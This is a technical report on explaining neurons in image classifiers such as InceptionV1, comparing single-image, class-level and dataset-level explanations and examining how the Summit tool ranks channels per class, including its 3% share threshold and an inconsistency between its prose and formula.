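# Explaining Neuron Behaviour Across Whole Classes and Datasets

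## Neurons, activation maps and levels of explanation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of small numerical filters whose settings are learned from labelled photographs. Because nobody chooses these settings by hand, researchers have to work out afterwards what each filter responds to. Most of the many tools they have built for this explain the network's behaviour on one photograph, rather than what it uses to recognize a whole class. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), which presents a visualization tool of the same name, lists extending explanations to "entire classes, and ultimately, datasets of images" as its first design challenge.

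Hohman and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that accurately labels photographs of tench, a yellow-brown fish. When they combined its internal responses over the whole class, they found that the prediction depends partly on a feature they describe as "hands holding fish". Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, found much the same with a different network and method. The image patches that counted most towards "tench" often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. They found that this happens because people tend to photograph a tench while holding it up like a trophy. The agreement between the studies suggests that the reliance on hands comes from the photographs rather than from one network or tool. An explanation of a single tench photograph might highlight a hand, but the reader would not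 know whether hands matter for tench in general.

### From photograph to class label

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. It is old and far from the best classifier today, but it is a convenient running example because much of the work on explaining neurons uses it. It was trained on images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in the version prepared for an annual recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class, and another 50 validation images per class. Each image has one label. Some classes are very similar (120 of them are dog breeds), so one would expect many classes to share features. Hohman and colleagues report that InceptionV1's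 five highest-scoring guesses include the correct class 89.5% of the time on this dataset.

A photograph enters the network as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a set of filters over this grid. A filter is a small block of weights; at each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. Over an evenly grey patch, the products cancel and the sum is 0. Over a patch with 0 (dark) in its left column and 1 (bright) in its right column, the sum is 3. This filter detects vertical edges that go from dark to bright, from left to right. An edge from bright to dark gives −3, but InceptionV1 sets all negative sums to zero, so the filter outputs 0 for that edge. The weights in a trained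 network are learned, and they may not correspond to a pattern as simple as an edge.

Each filter produces one grid of sums, and the layer stacks these grids. InceptionV1's first layer has 64 filters and moves them two pixels at a time, so its output is a block of 112 × 112 × 64 numbers: height, width and channels. The next layer treats this block the way the first layer treated the photograph, except that each of its filters now spans all the channels below. In symbols, channel *j* of a layer's output is

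$$Y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

where *X<sub>i</sub>* is channel *i* of the input, *C* is the number of input channels, *K<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>* is the slice of filter *j* that applies to channel *i*, and ∗ stands for the sliding multiplication and addition just described. The step that removes negative values follows. Between some layers the network also keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid.

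Most of InceptionV1 consists of nine modules. Each module runs filters of several sizes (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5) side by side and stacks their outputs into one block. The network has 22 layers with learned weights, but Hohman and colleagues follow earlier interpretability work and treat the outputs of the nine modules, named mixed3a to mixed5b, as its main layers. The layer sizes in the table come from the architecture that Szegedy and colleagues published, and the last column and the totals are calculated from them.

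| Main layer | Grid (height × width) | Channels | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed4b | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 | 163,072 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 | 40,768 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
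| All nine | | 5,488 | 1,235,584 |

After mixed5b, the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its 7 × 7 grid. A final layer turns these averages into 1,000 scores, one per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The numbers inside the block are activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article that uses the same network, pictures each layer's output as a cube. Slicing the cube at one position in the image gives every channel's response there, while slicing it at one channel gives that channel's responses at every position, which form its activation map. The article uses "neuron" only for a single cell of the cube. Hohman and colleagues use it for a whole channel, meaning a learned filter together with its output, and from here on this report uses both "neuron" and "channel" in that sense. It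 is more useful for studying classes because the same filter responds to a dog's ear wherever it appears in a photograph.

The channels respond to different features at different depths. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of a longer article with the same title, describes a progression in this network from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects. By mixed5a, there are channels for brass instruments and traffic lights. The progression is not perfectly clean. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes most of the synthetic images for mixed5b as nonsensical collages.

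### Showing what a neuron responds to

An activation map shows where in a photograph a channel's feature is present, and how strongly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* includes a channel that seems to detect floppy ears in a photograph of a labrador retriever. Such a channel's map, laid over the photograph as a heatmap, is bright where the feature is present and dark elsewhere. The map does not identify the feature, because a map that is bright around a dog's ear could belong to a detector of ears, brown fur or curved outlines.

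Feature visualization addresses that gap by making a picture for the neuron. The full article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes the procedure. It starts from an image of random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without constraints, the procedure finds noisy, high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron but look like nothing in a real photograph. Researchers therefore add constraints, for example by randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image a little before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes remain. With a strong constraint, such as a second network that has learned what natural images look like, it can be unclear how much of the picture came from the neuron and how much from the constraint.

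A dataset example is a real image, or a patch of one, that activates the neuron strongly. Such examples are easy to find by running the network over many photographs and keeping those with the highest activations. Real images are varied, and they also include photographs that activate the neuron only moderately, which can be studied too. Their weakness is that the same things often appear together in photographs. If the strongest examples for a neuron all show a person holding a fish, the neuron may respond to the hand, the fish or the combination. An optimized image can help separate these possibilities because it can leave out anything that does not raise the activation.

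Optimized images and dataset examples work best as checks on each other, as channel 143 of mixed4a illustrates. *Feature Visualization* first optimized a single image for this neuron, which showed eyes and downward-curving edges and wrongly suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. It then optimized several images together, with an added term that pushed them to differ. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the common element was mostly the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly fit this reading, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the neuron.

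To find out whether a neuron matters for the prediction, we need attribution, which estimates how much an input region or a neuron contributed to an output. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple version that multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the class score would rise if the activation rose. In an invented example, if the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 and each extra unit would add 0.5 to the labrador score, its attribution is 2. A channel with an activation of 10 but no effect on that score has an attribution of 0, so a strongly active neuron can be irrelevant to the class. The best-known form of attribution is the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the classification.

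The multiplication is an approximation, since the rate holds only near the current activation, and the paper acknowledges that no attribution method is clearly right. Attribution is difficult because what one part of an image contributes usually depends on the rest of the image. Brendel and Bethge avoided this problem by building BagNet, a network that scores every small patch of the image separately and averages the results, so each patch's contribution is exact. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, it still reaches 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Other classifiers combine information from distant parts of an image, so the contribution of each part can only be estimated.

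### One image, one class, one dataset

A single-image explanation describes the network's behaviour on one input. In the labrador case, it lists the channels that contributed to the label and maps where each was active. The explanation can be detailed and correct for that photograph and still give no information about how the network behaves on others.

A class-level explanation covers all images of one class, such as tench. This normally means all images that people labelled as that class, including those the network gets wrong. Brendel and Bethge explained the same network at both the image and class levels. They first drew heatmaps for ten randomly chosen test images. Then they ran the network over the entire validation set and, for each of several classes, kept the seven patches with the most evidence for the class from images with that label and the seven with the most from images with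 other labels. The network relied on beaks to recognise flamingos, which can lead to confusion with storks. The patches from images with other labels were at least as informative. They showed that the network counted typewriter keys as evidence for handheld computers and text on T-shirts as evidence for book jackets. However, the seven strongest patches are extremes, so they do not show in how many tench photographs the fingers made a difference.

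A dataset-level explanation covers the images of every class together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents one for InceptionV1, in the form of a large grid of pictures. Each cell represents the average of many activations and is labelled with the class that this average most supports. Cells that summarize more activations are larger. Readers can find regions for food, buildings, plants and animal ears without picking a class first.

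In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey of visualization tools for neural networks, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) make a simpler distinction between analysing single instances and analysing groups. A group can be a class or any other set that a user defines. They note that group analysis shows average behaviour but may lose some detail.

Feature visualizations alone fit none of these levels, because an optimized image describes a neuron without reference to any particular photograph. For example, the optimized images for channel 9 of mixed5a show that it responds to many kinds of balls, but not which of the 1,000 classes the channel matters for or how much. Explaining a class requires knowing which neurons matter for it, and that information has to come from photographs of the class.

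### Three meanings of scalability

Researchers who describe an explanation method as scaling may mean any of three things. One is coverage, the number of images the explanation applies to. In ImageNet, an explanation can cover a single image, a class of up to 1,300 images, or the whole training set of about 1.28 million.

Another is the computation needed, which the survey by Hohman and colleagues calls system scalability. A tool has to handle large networks without becoming slow or delaying the people who develop them, and this is hardest for interactive tools that must prepare data before they can draw anything. Brendel and Bethge measured about 570 images per second for ResNet-50, a common classifier. At that speed, one pass over the ImageNet training set takes under 40 minutes. Storage grows faster. Keeping every activation in InceptionV1's nine main layers would require storing about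 1.6 trillion numbers, or roughly 6.3 terabytes at four bytes each. Keeping one number per channel and image cuts this to about 28 gigabytes, but no longer records where in the image the channel was active.

The survey calls the remaining problem visual scalability, meaning how much a screen can show and a reader can take in. Faster hardware does not help much. If a tool draws each activation map as a thumbnail of 50 × 50 pixels, a screen of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels holds 798 of them, so the 5,488 maps for one photograph fill seven screens. A class of 1,300 photographs has more than seven million maps. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that even the hundreds of channels in one layer can overwhelm a user, and that the many channels with slight effects on the output would take hours to go through for a single image.

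A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Heatmaps for every photograph in ImageNet would give full coverage and take a tolerable amount of computation, but there would be too many for anyone to read. A class's accuracy covers all its images, takes little computation and is easy to read, but it doesn't show which features the network used. High accuracy on tench, for example, would not have shown that the network was using fingers to recognise the fish.

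## Why neuron tools show one image at a time, and where this fails

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents a single-image tool that is a useful example because it combines several techniques that other tools use separately, and because the article discusses what these techniques miss. Suppose a user gives the tool a photograph of a Labrador retriever.

### One photograph, step by step

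The tool runs the photograph through the network once (a forward pass) and keeps the activations from each main layer. In mixed4d, for example, it gets 528 values at each of 14 × 14 positions. It then takes one position, such as the one over the dog's ear, sorts the channels by their activation there and puts each channel's feature visualization beside its value. The article calls this pairing a semantic dictionary. The user sees a picture of a floppy ear, followed by pictures for the next strongest channels, where they would otherwise see only channel numbers and values.

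According to the article, pictures are better than words because a word can hide differences between channels. For example, the label "floppy ear" would fit several channels in InceptionV1 that seem to respond to slightly different ear lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings.

The tool shows the whole photograph at once by making a picture for each position from the combination of channels active there. It arranges these pictures in a grid that matches the layout of the photograph and enlarges the cells where the network responded most strongly. Users can compare grids from different layers to see edges in earlier layers and parts of objects in later ones.

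The grid shows what the network detected, but not what affected its answer, so the tool adds attribution. When the user hovers over a position, a legend lists the classes that the activations there supported most. The user can also start from the channels that contributed most to the label. Hovering over a channel overlays its activation map on the photograph as a heatmap, and clicking on it shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it. In the article's comparison of two candidate labels for one photograph, the tool filters mixed4d's channels by their attribution to the two classes, and the user hovers over each channel to see where it was active.

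This is a lot of information even for one photograph, so the article groups the activations. The tool rearranges mixed4d's block into a table with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. Matrix factorization then approximates the table with a few groups, each consisting of a mixture of channels and a map of where that mixture occurs. With six groups, for example, 103,488 numbers shrink to 4,344, and the user has six pictures and six heatmaps to look at. However, the groups fit only the photograph that produced them. According to the article, reusing them on another image would not be effective. Each image therefore needs its own set, which makes explanations of different images harder to compare.

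### Reasons for the format

The article does not explain why it works with one image at a time, so some of the reasons here come from people who built or studied similar tools, and others are inferences from how the techniques work.

The best-documented reason is that users often want to know about a particular case. *ACTIVIS* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) describes design sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, and reports that following one example through a model was a natural way for them to understand it. Many kept their own collections of examples whose correct labels they knew, and they were mostly interested in a small number of these. This evidence comes from one company, where people worked with text and tables of numbers as well as images, so it may not describe everyone who studies image classifiers.

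Photographs are also difficult to group. *DendroMap* (2022), which presents a tool for exploring large image datasets, points out that images have no attributes beyond their class labels. An analyst can't filter photographs for those that contain a hand, as they could filter a table of customers by age, unless somebody has labelled the hands. ImageNet's labels do provide 1,000 groups, which makes the class an obvious next step up from the single image.

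Speed probably matters too, although this is an inference. At the rate Brendel and Bethge measured for ResNet-50, a forward pass takes about two milliseconds per image. A channel's feature visualization does not depend on the photograph, so the tool can prepare it beforehand and respond almost immediately. The grid of combined pictures is slower because each cell needs its own optimization. Summaries of many images take longer still: Hohman and colleagues report a few minutes for one class on a single GPU, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports several minutes to several hours for an atlas.

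A more basic obstacle is that an activation map lines up only with its own photograph. Suppose a channel that responds to floppy ears produces a 3 × 3 map. In one photograph the ear is at the top left, so the map has a 9 there and zeros elsewhere. In another the 9 is at the bottom right, and a third photograph has no ear, so its map is all zeros. If we add up the absolute differences between matching cells, the two maps with ears are 18 apart, while each is only 9 away from the map without one.

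Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2025) ran into this problem in *ChannelExplorer* when they compared real activation maps pixel by pixel. The distances between images of the same class were nearly identical to those between images of different classes. They got clear differences only after reducing each map to a single number, a step that a heatmap over one photograph doesn't need.

Attribution has a similar limitation because it multiplies a channel's activation by a rate, and both come from one photograph. The activation changes from one photograph to the next, and the rate generally does too, so the same channel can support a class in one context and count against it in another. If its attribution is +2 in one photograph and −2 in another, the average is 0, the same as for a channel that had no effect in either.

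Attribution for a whole class is still possible. The atlas averages attributions over many images, and the problem largely disappears at mixed5b, after which the network only averages each channel and takes a weighted sum to get the class scores. An extra unit of activation there has the same effect on those scores in every image. In earlier layers, an average can hide opposite effects. Single-image tools avoid this because they don't average across images.

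### Summit's first challenge

Hohman and colleagues argue that much of the work on explaining neural networks stops at the strongest activations or attributions for a single image. They say that inspecting such explanations soon becomes tiresome for "more than a handful of images". They add that because each image may contain different objects, users who want to know what the network has learned about a class must compare many explanations and find the common elements by hand.

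These complaints form the first of five design challenges behind Summit:

- C1, scalability: extend explanations from single images to classes and eventually to whole datasets.
- C2, influence: find the connections between layers that best represent a class. This is difficult in a convolutional network because one channel contributes a whole map to the next layer, rather than a single weighted value.
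- C3, visualization: combine the important channels and connections into one readable account of a class.
- C4, interaction: let users explore hundreds or thousands of classes, with both an overview and a way to examine particular features.
- C5, research access: make this possible for people without large computing resources.

C1 comes first because a tool must be able to combine the measurements from many photographs before it can draw a class (C3) or let users browse 1,000 classes (C4). Hohman and colleagues similarly separate C1, which is about producing the summaries, from C4, which is about working with them.

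Hohman and colleagues present C1 as their own assessment and do not cite a user study for it. In sessions at Facebook, Kahng and colleagues learned that inspecting examples individually can be tedious and can sometimes hinder insight, which supports the complaint about tedium. The two papers share an author, though, so they are not fully independent.

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues restated the problem six years after Summit, drawing on earlier work and on discussions with experts in deep learning and visualization. Their first challenge is the large number of channels. They say that analysing more than a few images is tedious, and that users must compare several channels to find common features and work out which ones help with the task. Their wording is close to that of Summit, which they cite, so this should not count as a separate discovery. They add that people are bad at judging differences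 in magnitude across many images placed side by side. If so, even a patient user may reach the wrong conclusion.

Even their own tool has a limit. They found it usable, with minor slowness, with up to 700 images from ten classes, but more images typically made the display ineffective. That is an average of 70 images per class, far fewer than ImageNet provides.

### How much there is to inspect

Suppose a single-image tool shows the five strongest channels in each of InceptionV1's nine main layers. A user who wants to go through a whole class of 1,300 photographs then has

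$$1{,}300 \times 9 \times 5 = 58{,}500$$

items to inspect, where an item is one channel's picture together with its heatmap on one photograph. At ten seconds each, this takes 162.5 hours, or about four working weeks. The smallest class, with 732 images, still has 32,940 items, and the full training set has about 57.7 million. Five channels per layer is an arbitrary choice, but a modest one. The grids described above have 2,646 cells per photograph across the nine layers, which comes to 3.4 million cells for a class of 1,300.

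A sensible user would not inspect all of this. These layers have only 5,488 channels, so the same pictures recur and become familiar. The user could also take a random sample. Thirty photographs give 1,350 items, which take just under four hours to inspect. If the network uses a feature in one photograph out of ten, about 96% of such samples will include it at least once. For a feature as common as the hands in tench photographs, ten photographs might well be enough to raise suspicion.

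Sampling is less useful for measuring how common a feature is. If a feature appears in half the photographs of a class, a sample of 30 could easily contain from 10 to 20 photographs that show it. Sampling also helps mainly when the user already has a class in mind. Searching all 1,000 classes for unexpected features, at 30 photographs each, brings the total back up to 1.35 million items. The number of items to inspect is therefore a stronger reason to search many classes automatically than to summarize one class that somebody already suspects.

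The user must also remember what the earlier photographs showed. One labrador might be lying on a sofa and another holding a ball, and channels for sofas and balls could be among the strongest in those photographs. Neither explanation separates the channels that respond to labradors from those that respond to whatever else was in the picture. Kahng and colleagues point out that a user learns little from the activations of a 100-neuron layer for one example, but with several examples side by side can notice that some neurons respond more strongly to certain inputs. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares the task to understanding millions of numbers, for which people use a histogram instead of reading them one by one. Most of the task is keeping a tally, which a computer can do.

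### Why galleries of neurons do not close the gap

A tool can have a page for each neuron instead of going through photographs one by one. The best-known example is OpenAI Microscope, which covers every significant layer and neuron of eight or nine vision models (OpenAI's announcement gives both numbers), including InceptionV1. According to InfoQ (2020), Microscope offers feature visualizations, plots of a neuron's responses to families of synthetic images, and images that make the neuron fire strongly.

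Such a gallery helps researchers check claims about neurons. OpenAI gives the example of a researcher who suspects that channel 447 of mixed4c detects cars, and that the network builds this detector from a wheel detector and a window detector in the layer below. Other researchers can open all three pages and judge for themselves. Visualizing a network systematically can take hundreds of GPU hours, but once someone has done it, looking up a neuron takes seconds instead of minutes. OpenAI says this quick feedback helped its researchers discover unexpected features.

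Finding a neuron's strongest examples means searching every photograph in the dataset, but a gallery displays very few of those photographs. Summit's interface uses this kind of display, with ten image patches per channel. Ten patches can come from at most ten classes, so at least 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not appear. If a finger detector's ten strongest responses were to photographs of sticking plasters, its gallery would not show any tench, a kind of fish, even if the detector also responded moderately to hundreds of tench photographs and affected their labels.

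Showing more of a neuron's responses solves part of this problem. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, mentions a method that divides a neuron's range of activations into five buckets and explains each one separately. This would show moderate responses, but someone studying tench would still need to know how often the neuron responds to tench and whether the response changes the prediction. *LINE* (2026) automatically produces text labels and pictures for neurons and suggests collecting them in catalogues of findings about models. A label such as "fingers" makes a neuron easier to find but, like an optimized image, doesn't show which classes the neuron matters for.

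*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) classifies neuron-level explanations as "global" because they describe the model rather than its behaviour on one input. A reader might take "global" to mean that the explanation covers every class, but it doesn't have to.

Networks also don't use neurons one at a time. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to the 26 letters of the alphabet. Knowing the letters is less informative than seeing how they commonly combine into words. To explain how a network recognizes tench, we also need to know which neurons are active together in tench photographs, and a gallery page about one neuron doesn't show that.

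### When one image is the right choice

Sometimes people need an explanation of a single decision rather than a summary of a class. Suppose a classifier marks a patient's scan as showing a tumour and a doctor wants to contest the result. A class-level explanation might show that the network usually relies on the outline of the mass, but the doctor needs to know what it relied on in this scan, which could be a marker or a scratch that appears in no other scan.

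Researchers are still developing explanations of this kind. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) produces a heatmap for one input from a minimal set of concepts sufficient to preserve the network's prediction. This is closer to what someone contesting a decision needs than a list of strongly active channels, since a channel can be active without affecting the prediction. The doctor would still have to judge whether the concepts are good medical reasons.

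Diagnosing an error also usually starts with one image. A talk on Summit by Hohman and colleagues opens with a single wrong prediction, "truck", and two kinds of heatmap that might explain it, then moves on to millions of images. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* compares two candidate labels, which suits this task well because the user can see which channels favoured the wrong label and find them in the photograph.

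But one error is rarely enough to decide what to fix. Kahng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user, Susan, whose network sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. She notices that it often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description, and that many of these questions begin with "What is". She selects all questions that begin this way and looks at their average activations. The pattern looks scattered, which suggests to her that the network has not learned to tell these questions apart, so she decides to train more models with different settings. Reading individual questions gives her the idea, but she needs the group to see how far the problem extends.

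Kahng and colleagues therefore required their tool to support both kinds of analysis at once. It displays activations in a table with one column per neuron. A row can show a single example or the average over a class, so a user can place a misclassified example directly below its class and see which neurons activated differently.

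## Ranking the neurons that matter for a class

A program has to reduce the data twice to show a whole class in one row of a table, as the tool by Kahng and colleagues does with averages. It first turns each activation map into a single number, then combines the numbers from all photographs of the class into one score per channel. For a class of 1,300 photographs in mixed4d, the first step reduces 196 values per map to one, and the second reduces 1,300 values per channel to one.

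Hohman and colleagues suggest that Summit could measure importance with relevance scores, a form of attribution, instead of activations, but they note that a tool would still have to aggregate over positions and photographs. The way it does each can change which channel ranks highest.

### From an activation map to one number

Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues tried four ways of summarizing a map in ChannelExplorer. The map *I* is *w* cells wide and *h* cells high, and *I(x, y)* is the value in cell *(x, y)*.

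- The maximum is $\max_{x,y} |I(x,y)|$. It ignores how much of the photograph produced a response, so ten hands can give the same value as one.
- The mean is $\frac{1}{wh}\sum_{x,y}|I(x,y)|$. It uses every cell, but it ignores how the activation is distributed. A strong response in a small area can have the same mean as a weak response everywhere.
- The L2 norm is $\sqrt{\sum_{x,y} I(x,y)^2}$. Squaring gives strong cells more weight than they have in the mean, but the result still mixes strength with area.
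- The thresholded sum adds up $|I(x,y)|$ over the cells where it exceeds a threshold *T*. It ignores weak responses completely. Otsu's algorithm chooses *T* by looking for the value that best divides the cells into a high group and a low group.

All four discard the location of the response within the photograph, which lets a tool compare photographs whose activation maps do not line up.

Three invented 3 × 3 maps show how much the choice matters. In each, the cells outside the main response have a weak background value of 1.

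| Map | Maximum | Mean | L2 norm | Thresholded sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell at 9 | 9 | 1.9 | 9.4 | 9 |
| Three cells at 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 15 |
| Six cells at 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 18 |

Ranking by the maximum puts the map with one strong cell first, while ranking by the thresholded sum puts it last. The mean gives the other two maps the same score.

Summit summarizes each channel by its maximum value. Hohman and colleagues reason that a channel roughly represents a concept, so its highest value indicates how strongly the concept is present, whereas a mean could dampen a relevant channel. This makes sense for small objects. If a hand covers 5 of the 196 cells in a mixed4d map and the channel has a value of 8 there and 0 elsewhere, the maximum is 8 but the mean is only about 0.2. However, the maximum depends on a single cell, whose high value could be due to an incidental detail in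 the photograph.

There is also a good case for using the mean in mixed5b, because InceptionV1 averages each channel in that layer over the grid before computing the class scores. Suppose one channel has a value of 10 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, and another has a value of 10 in all 49 cells. Both have a maximum of 10, but their means are about 0.2 and 10. If both channels have the same weight for tench, the second adds 49 times as much to the tench score. Summit nevertheless uses the maximum in all nine layers.

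Hohman and colleagues argue for the maximum but don't compare it with the alternatives. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues compared all four functions, and the maximum did not do especially well. They report that the L2 norm, the thresholded sum and the mean worked about equally well in two of ChannelExplorer's views, which show how similarly a layer responds to different photographs. In a third view, a heatmap with one row per channel and one column per photograph, they preferred the thresholded sum and made it the default.

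They judged the heatmap by its number of consistent stripes, which appear when a channel responds strongly to all photographs of one class. They counted the most stripes with the thresholded sum in mixed10, the last convolutional layer of InceptionV3, a successor to InceptionV1. The heatmap covered 25 photographs, five from each of five classes. This is a small visual comparison on a different network, so it does not show that the choice made in Summit was wrong. ChannelExplorer is also designed to find channels that separate classes, while Summit is designed to find the features present in one class.

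All four of ChannelExplorer's formulas treat a strongly negative value like a strongly positive one, and the tool applies them before the step that sets negative values to zero. In a layer whose output still contains negative values, a channel could therefore get a high score for a negative response that the network then sets to zero.

### From many photographs to one score

Averaging each channel's values over the class is the obvious way to combine the photographs, but a few extreme photographs can distort the average. Suppose a layer has four channels, A to D, and a class has five photographs with the following maxima.

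| Photograph | A | B | C | D | Strongest channel | Channels kept by a 50% share rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 6 | 2 | 2 | A | A |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | B | B |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | B | B |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | B | B |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | B | B and C |
| Mean | 6.8 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 | | |

Channel A ranks first by mean, with 6.8 against 5.6 for B, but only because of the first photograph. It barely responds to the other four. Ranking the channels by how often each is the strongest puts B first, with four photographs to A's one. B is the better choice for someone who wants to know what the network usually detects in this class.

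Summit offers two ways of counting. One records the *k* channels with the highest maxima for each photograph in the class, then counts how many times each channel was recorded. The example above used *k* = 1.

Hohman and colleagues point out that a fixed *k* doesn't fit every photograph. If one channel responds far more strongly than the rest, the method still records *k* − 1 others. If many channels respond about equally, it records only *k* of them. With *k* = 2 in the example, the first photograph would count once for A and once for B, although A's maximum is five times as high. B would then score five out of five.

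The other way of counting, which this report calls the share rule, lets the number of channels vary. For each photograph, Summit divides each channel's maximum by the sum of all maxima in the layer, so the shares add up to 100%. It then records channels from the largest share down until their combined share exceeds a threshold.

With a threshold of 50%, the rule keeps only A for the first photograph, where A has 30 out of 40, or 75%. For the second, third and fourth, it keeps only B, which has 60% each time. In the fifth photograph, B has only 40%, so the rule also keeps C, which brings the total to 70%. The final counts are one for A, four for B, one for C and none for D.

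Dividing by the sum is enough to correct the ranking here. If we average the shares instead of counting, B gets 47% and A gets 23%, because the first photograph no longer has four times the weight of each of the others. Counting adds a score that is easy to interpret, namely that B was among the strongest channels in four photographs out of five. But the count doesn't reflect how far a channel is from the cutoff, so one that only just makes the list counts as much as one with twice its activation, and one that always just misses the list gets zero.

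Counting also ranks rare features low by design. If the first photograph belonged to a real subgroup of the class, such as fish photographed underwater, A's low score would be misleading.

### Summit's 3% threshold

Hohman and colleagues chose the share rule for activations because they noticed that the maxima often followed a power law, with a few channels having very high values and most having low ones. They set the threshold at 3%. Their phrase "top 3% of channels" is easy to misread, because the 3% is a share of the activation, not of the number of channels.

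The 3% threshold also limits how many channels the rule records per photograph. If all 528 channels in mixed4d had the same maximum, each would hold about 0.19% of the sum, and the rule would need 16 channels to exceed 3%. Any unevenness makes the strongest channels' shares larger, so the rule records at most 16. In mixed5b, which has 1,024 channels, it records at most 31. If a single channel holds more than 3% by itself, the rule records only that one. The ranking therefore uses a small number of channels per photograph and ignores the rest of the layer, which can hold up to 97% of the summed maxima.

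The Summit paper is inconsistent about when to stop recording channels. Its prose describes recording them until their combined share exceeds the threshold, including the channel that crosses it. Its formula takes the largest number of channels whose combined share does not exceed the threshold, so it always keeps one channel fewer.

In the five-photograph example, the formula keeps only B for the fifth photograph and nothing for the other four, because the strongest channel in each of those exceeds 50% alone. B's count drops from four to one, and A's from one to zero. At a 3% threshold, the effect would usually be milder, because a mixed5b channel would need a maximum about 31 times the average to exceed the threshold alone. In mixed3a, which has only 256 channels, about eight times the average would be enough.

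Hohman and colleagues probably intended the rule as the prose describes it, because they introduced it partly to handle photographs in which one channel dominates, and the formula would ignore those photographs. The notation in the nearby definition of the shares is also loose. It uses the number of images, but a sum over one photograph's values needs the number of channels.

The released code handles activations and connections separately. *influence.py*, the script that counts connections between layers, always keeps five channels and has no share threshold, so it does not resolve the question. In *summit notebooks*, the collection of code behind the tool, Hohman, Park and colleagues say that a different file, activation-matrices.ipynb, generates the activation counts. Anyone who wants to reproduce Summit's rankings should check the stopping rule in that file rather than rely on the formula.

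Little published evidence shows how sensitive the results are to the 3% setting. Hohman and colleagues report few differences in their tests as the number of images grew, but they give no figures. More images make each count more stable, but they can't correct a threshold that records too few or too many channels.

### The class-by-channel matrix

The counts for one layer form a matrix with one row per class and one column per channel. In symbols, if $R_i$ is the set of channels that the rule records for photograph *i*, the entry for class *c* and channel *j* is

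$$A_{cj} = \#\{\,i \text{ in class } c : j \in R_i\,\}$$

In the example, the row for the class is (1, 4, 1, 0). For mixed4d on ImageNet, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 528 columns. Summit computes a matrix for each of the nine main layers, using only a forward pass for each photograph.

The nine matrices together have about 5.5 million entries, whereas keeping every maximum for the ImageNet training set would take about seven billion numbers. Both figures assume 5,484 channels in total, including the 508 that *influence.py* lists for mixed4a, four fewer than in the published architecture. But the matrices don't record which photographs contributed to a count. If two channels each have a count of 500 in a class of 1,000 photographs, they may have responded to the same 500 photographs or to different halves of the class.

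Classes also differ in size, so a comparison between them should use proportions. A count of 600 is 82% of a class with 732 photographs but 46% of a class with 1,300.

A row can show how concentrated the network's response to a class is. In mixed5a, Hohman and colleagues found a few channels with high counts for strawberry but many channels with lower counts for drum. They take this to mean that the layer already has specific detectors for strawberries, while it represents a drum by combining several detectors. But drum photographs may instead be more varied and activate different channels from one photograph to the next, and the counts alone aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

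### Channels that are strong in every class

A high count shows that a channel often responds strongly to a class, but it may respond just as strongly to everything else. Hohman and colleagues found five channels like this in Summit's results, which seemed to detect nothing relevant in any photograph. They call these channels non-semantic. Channel 67 of mixed3a, for example, responds to the frame of the image. The others are channel 190 of mixed3a and channels 390, 399 and 412 of mixed3b.

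Hohman and colleagues checked the five channels by hand in more than 100 classes and by computation in all 1,000. Summit had listed the channels as important features of many classes because they kept producing high activations. The researchers excluded these channels and reran the whole aggregation.

Finding which channels the five displaced requires a new count without them, because under the share rule a channel that is always strong uses up part of the 3%. Suppose channels 67 and 190 held 2% and 1.5% of the summed maxima for a photograph. Together they would exceed the threshold, and the rule would record no other channel in mixed3a. Deleting the five columns from the finished matrices would not have restored the channels that were left out.

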